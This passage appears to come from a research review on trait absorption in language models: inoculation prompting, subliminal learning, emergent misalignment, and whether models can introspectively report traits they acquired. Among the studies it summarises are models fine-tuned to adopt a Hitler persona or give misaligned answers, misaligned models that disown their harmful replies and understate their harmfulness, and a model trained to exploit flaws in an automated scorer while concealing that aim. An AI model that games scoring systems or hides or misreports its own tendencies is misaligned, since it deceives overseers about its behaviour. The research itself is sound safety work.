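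The main limitation of inoculation is that the model may still have the trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler, along with 3,000 harmless examples, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without this instruction, seven of the ten resulting models identified as Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. With the instruction, they did so nearly 100% of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often made them identify as Hitler. Fewer prompts had this effect after training with a more specific instruction, to answer as a well-known person from the twentieth century might.

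Models trained on insecure code that users had asked for had seemed to avoid broad misalignment, but the same team found that they could still give misaligned answers. When the researchers framed ordinary questions as material for a class, as in the training data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3% of the time.

Other researchers have seen similar leaks. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), an invented word marked the contexts in which a model could misbehave, but other cues, and even instructions that negated the original instruction, could also bring out the misbehaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that revive a trait most strongly are those whose activations are closest to the inoculation prompt's. This resembles the finding that emergent misalignment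 is strongest on prompts that the model represents much like its training data.

Inoculation may work better in practice than in these tests. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used it in training its production models, where a model probably learns from answers it wrote itself. When Dubiński's team trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, the inoculation prompt later triggered misalignment in 11.6% of answers if the model had written its own training data, and in 21.6% if another model had. Opposite and harmless versions of the prompt triggered no misalignment when the model had written its own data.

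### Is this like telling people how two things are related?

People who see a medicine beside a sick child will like the medicine more if they know that it prevents the illness. Inoculation prompting also changes what a learner takes from examples by adding an explanation rather than altering the examples, though the two cases have little else in common.

For people, the meaning of the relation matters. In the owl experiment, though, "love" and "hate" had the same effect, and prompts with the opposite meaning could revive the Hitler persona. Meaning matters somewhat for networks too, since irrelevant instructions don't work, but Tan and colleagues found that an instruction can also work through an arbitrary association. After they taught a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob", that instruction worked as an inoculation against Spanish. It only had to make Spanish more likely,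 even if it gave no reason for answering in Spanish.

The explanation also has different later effects in people and in models. A person who learns that a medicine prevents an illness can remember this and use it whenever they judge the medicine, so the explanation changes their attitude. An inoculated model behaves well when the explanation is absent but may show the trait when it returns, so the explanation seems mostly to change when the trait appears.

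The studies of human memory that Russin and colleagues describe may be a closer parallel. When people can easily work out an answer from what is in front of them, they make fewer errors and retain less. An inoculation prompt similarly lets the model produce the response from its input, so training needs to change the parameters less. But people in those studies were trying to learn associations, and nobody seems to have tested whether asking people to show a habit stops them from acquiring it.

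### How much exposure each learner gets

Human experiments usually involve far less exposure than experiments on trait absorption in networks.

| Learner | What it learned | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Infants | Words in continuous speech | Four words, 45 times each |
| Adults | A slight liking for a cartoon figure | 20 pairings for each figure |
| Adults | An artificial grammar, with feedback | 480 strings |
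| Small networks | The same grammar | 500 strings, once each |
| GPT-4.1 | Identifying as Hitler | 90 facts, seven times each |
| GPT-4o | Broad misalignment | 6,000 examples of insecure code |
| GPT-4.1 | A preference for owls | About 30,000 lists of numbers |

A person who spent five seconds on each list in the owl experiment would need about 42 hours to read them all. An hour-long version with human participants could therefore show no effect simply because it was too short.

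The small networks in the table learned the grammar from about as many strings as people did, so networks don't always need more exposure. Learning from a prompt can also be quick. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, repeated pairs of tokens in the prompts of six open models, which learned to complete 90% to 100% of the pairs. But too much repetition could make a model worse at this. One version of Llama 2 began to decline after about 40 repetitions, and Mistral-7B after about 3,000.

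The number of examples needed seems to depend heavily on how much information each one contains and what the learner already knows. A model trained on a lot of text about Hitler needs few hints to identify him, whereas any one list of numbers contains almost no information about owls. People also start with years of experience, which the table leaves out. The examples are also counted in different units, since a training program typically combines several into one adjustment of the parameters, while a person may think about a single striking event many times.

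More of the same data does not always produce a proportionally larger effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. When they increased the share of insecure code from 20% to 90%, the rate of misaligned answers to questions in a code-like format rose from 22.3% to 25.0%. In ordinary conversation, the rate stayed below 0.4% in both cases.

People can also miss a regularity after seeing as many examples as networks are given, as they did in the serial reaction time experiment with 60,000 practice trials.

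## Can a network report what it has absorbed?

In the surveillance task, people's preference for one cartoon figure showed what they had learned, and their descriptions of the pairings showed what they were aware of. The equivalent for a language model is to compare its behavior after training with what it can accurately report about itself. This comparison doesn't assume that the model is conscious. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) use "introspection" to mean giving accurate information about one's own operations that must come from access to them, with or without any experience of doing so.

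A model could report three different things.

| What the learner reports | Person in the surveillance task | Model in the owl experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The trait | "I prefer this figure" | "My favourite animal is the owl" |
| The regularity in the data | "It kept appearing with pleasant words" | "Some numbers were unusually common" |
| The training as the source | "I like it because of those words" | "I like owls because of the numbers I was trained on" |

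In subliminal learning, researchers usually measure the trait by verbal report. Blank and colleagues asked each student 50 questions like "What is your favorite animal?", and Nief and colleagues mention replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Such a reply shows that the student acquired the preference, so it can't serve as a separate test of awareness. Nobody seems to have asked these students what was odd about the numbers or where their preference came from.

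### Describing a tendency that no example stated

Other experiments train models on a behaviour without describing it, then ask the models to describe it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that consistently favoured a risky option over a safe one but never labelled the choice as risky. In a sample result given in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model asked about its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries answered "Risk-seeking". Models fine-tuned on insecure code likewise described their code as insecure. Researchers call this behavioural self-awareness.

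In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments with open models and the smallest possible LoRA addition, rank 1 in a single layer. The models described themselves accurately in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about code. A third model had learned to steer another player into saying a secret word. It identified its target in 66% of answers when the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

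Many of the questions were blunt, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", and needed only a one-word answer. A model could answer correctly just because training had made the word "insecure" more likely. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found something close to this. Fine-tuning a model on risky or safe choices mostly added the same steering vector to its activations, whatever text it was processing. For the safe model, the words most closely associated with this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". When the researchers trained only a single vector and left the rest of the model unchanged, the model described its attitude to risk just as accurately.

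*Emergent Introspective Awareness* takes a result of this kind as a sign that self-description depends partly on an introspective mechanism. But a push towards the general concept of risk could change both the model's choices and its self-description without the model examining either. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. A report must depend on something inside the model that nobody could work out from the input, and it must come from a process that represents the model's own states. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold could be accurate without meeting the second condition. The reports in the risk experiments meet the first condition, because the question doesn't reveal how the model was trained, but the experiments don't show whether they meet the second.

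Plunkett and colleagues used a harder test, which a model can't pass with a one-word association. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices made on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and these weights never appeared in the training data. The researchers estimated the weights each model used from its new choices, then asked it to state them. The stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 in GPT-4o and 0.50 in GPT-4o-mini. The models' answers from before fine-tuning correlated with the same estimated weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result.

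Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, close to the best human figure of about 0.80. Plunkett and colleagues don't conclude that the models introspected, because learning the choices may also have taught them to give matching descriptions.

### Naming the regularity and the source

Models can sometimes name a regularity that no single training example reveals. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues repeated, a model learned the distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, then had to say which city it was. In another, it learned the outputs of a function, such as 3x + 2, that had been given a meaningless name, and had to describe the function.

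Success depended heavily on the training method. The model almost never named the function or city when trained with LoRA on every layer, but with LoRA on one well-chosen layer it often named the function and sometimes the city. A researcher who had tried only the first method could have wrongly concluded that models can't put such regularities into words.

There is much less evidence about whether models can name their training as the source of a trait. The closest evidence is from a small study by Terry (2026), *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. Terry fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on 99 answers naming a favourite team from the American South, and another on 98 naming teams from coastal states. Both copies' political opinions shifted, though not in a consistently liberal or conservative direction. For example, the original model almost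 always rated its support for gay marriage 9 out of 9, while the fine-tuned copies occasionally gave a 1.

When Terry asked the Southern model to explain a rating of 1, it sometimes defended the number and sometimes replied that the rating should have been a 9. Other explanations were incoherent. People also often invent explanations for their own behaviour, as Singh and colleagues note. Terry sorted the replies into five categories, none of which was for mentioning the fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show how often a model would mention it. The risk experiments don't test this either. One of their questions states that the model has been fine-tuned to choose lotteries in a particular way and asks which way, so the model has to identify only the trait, not its source.

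### Do self-ratings track misalignment?

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models can report their own emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, another model scored the most harmful of ten replies to each of 320 provocative questions, and the models rated themselves in several formats. Both scores below range from 0 to 1 and were close to 0 for the original models.

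| Training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia answers, then correct ones | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79. Some of this correlation probably just reflects the difference between the original and fine-tuned models. The second row is more worrying because retraining improved the trivia models' descriptions of themselves more than their behaviour. It cut their self-ratings by about 77% but their measured harmfulness by only about 39%. This gap was mainly in the two smaller model sizes.

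The relationship also depends on the model's training data. Weckauff and colleagues tested six harmful Qwen models. Three always picked the description of an aligned AI, yet they answered 65% to 97% of the test questions harmfully, counting the worst of ten replies to each question. The other three, trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice, picked the misaligned description at least 96% of the time.

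The three models that chose the aligned description also tended to disown their harmful answers. Given one of its own replies and an alternative, the insecure-code model picked its own 97% of the time if it was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was very harmful. Yet when asked to rate their own misalignment, the three models gave scores between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. The choice between two descriptions would not have revealed this change on its own.

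Even an accurate rating may not come from self-examination. If training makes a model act like a malicious character, it can call itself malicious because such a character would. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment corresponded to almost unrelated directions in the models' activations, which would explain how one can change without the other.

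### Is the answer about this model?

Under the information criterion, an awareness test has to measure knowledge of whatever drives the behaviour. A question that begins "Would you..." may fail this criterion even though it seems to meet it, because the model could answer from general knowledge about AI assistants.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with 12 models and nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in different school and university subjects when a user objected. The models then predicted their own rates. These were ordinary tendencies that the researchers had not trained into the models.

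| What the model was asked to predict | Average correlation with its behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its own behaviour, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own behaviour, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The behaviour of capable AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself therefore did not detectably improve its predictions. Averaging what the other models predicted about themselves worked better, with a correlation of 0.35. The word "you" did clearly affect answers about harmful behaviours, where models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

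Poor predictions are informative only if there was something particular to the model to predict. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this share as

1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.8 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.21. It was only about 0.04 for tests of knowledge, because models find much the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 for some tests of whether AI agents follow a company's policies. Failing to predict the second kind of behaviour is much better evidence of poor self-knowledge, although forecasting a long interaction is also difficult in itself.

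These results are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues. The random weights in that study were specific facts that the models couldn't have reported from general knowledge, and fine-tuning had just made those weights important. A trait absorbed by accident might resemble either case.

### Recovering a trait from outside

Hu and colleagues put a subliminally transmitted trait into words without questioning the student at all. Their method, SALVE, looks for the system prompt that makes the teacher's numbers most probable. The search makes sense because, for a prompted teacher, the average loss under a candidate prompt s is

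loss(s) = constant + D(s)

D(s) measures how much the model's predictions under prompt s differ from those under the teacher's real prompt. It can't be negative and is zero for the real prompt, so on average no other prompt can fit the numbers better.

SALVE can't try every possible prompt, so it starts with 128 adjustable vectors in place of a written prompt and tunes them to fit the numbers. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into sentences. In each round, it generates 64 continuations, keeps the four that best predict a sample of the numbers, and extends those. It recovered a prompt describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats" from a cat-loving teacher's numbers.

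Seven other methods of optimising prompts never identified the right animal. In one of them, a language model read examples of the data and suggested prompts. An eighth method, which SALVE builds on, succeeded in 7 of 20 runs, compared with 18 for SALVE.

This shows what an investigator can extract from the dataset, not what a student would report unprompted. SALVE uses a frozen copy of the original model and never examines the student. It also identified the animal from datasets that barely changed Llama students' preferences, so a successful search doesn't show that a student acquired the trait. The closest human equivalent would be an experimenter who worked out the hidden grammar from the letter strings without speaking to a participant.

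The method was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt naming the animal but discarded it because another prompt fitted the numbers better. Recovered prompts can also contain invented details. One recovered from data selected to encourage flattery included a remark about being judgmental about carbs.

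Amjith and colleagues examined changes to the student's LoRA parameters and identified the traits it had acquired, without seeing the training data. This is better evidence about what the student absorbed, but the researchers still identified the traits, rather than the student reporting them.

### When a model reports nothing

The sensitivity criterion requires a test that would detect the knowledge if it were there. Direct questions often fail this criterion. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to have known behaviours, then trained a single LoRA adapter across many of these models to make each one describe its own behaviours. Without the adapter, Qwen models of three sizes reported fewer than 10% of their learned behaviours. With it, the smallest model reported 38% and the largest 77%, including behaviours that the adapter had not been trained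 to report. The information was evidently in the parameters even when ordinary questions didn't bring it out.

The addition is also partly an investigator's tool, and it doesn't find everything. One model had learned 52 behaviours that exploited flaws in an automated scoring system and had been trained to conceal its aim. Its answers reported two of these behaviours without the addition and 16 with it, but never the aim of getting high scores. Even those 16 reports fall short of the information criterion, because they describe what the model does but not the aim behind it. Reports can also be false. With the addition, 15.8% of answers from models that were not hiding their abilities reported something of the kind, compared with 33.0% from two models that were.

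In all of these experiments, researchers had deliberately taught the behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) came closer to trait absorption by measuring whether 213 publicly available fine-tuned models had become safer or riskier as a side effect. Additions to the models, trained to report these changes, also worked to some extent on new models and new kinds of risk.

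A denial may also be a stock phrase. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) followed a small OLMo model through its training and measured how likely it was to complete the sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have..." with a denial of inner experience. The probability was still near zero after pretraining on four trillion tokens, and one stage of fine-tuning then multiplied it by about 200. A model trained in this way might deny having a favourite animal whether or not it had absorbed a preference for one.

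How much a failure to report means therefore depends on how often the test succeeds when the trait is present. Suppose that half of a group of models have a trait, and that models without it never claim to have it. If a question reveals the trait in 10% of the models that have it, a model that reports nothing still has a chance of

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

of having the trait, barely lower than before anyone asked. If the question reveals it 77% of the time, the chance falls to about 19%. To know which of these applies, researchers have to try the question on similar models that they already know have the trait. Without that check, a model's failure to report a trait shows only that this question didn't bring it out. It doesn't show that the trait is absent, or that the model has no usable information about it.
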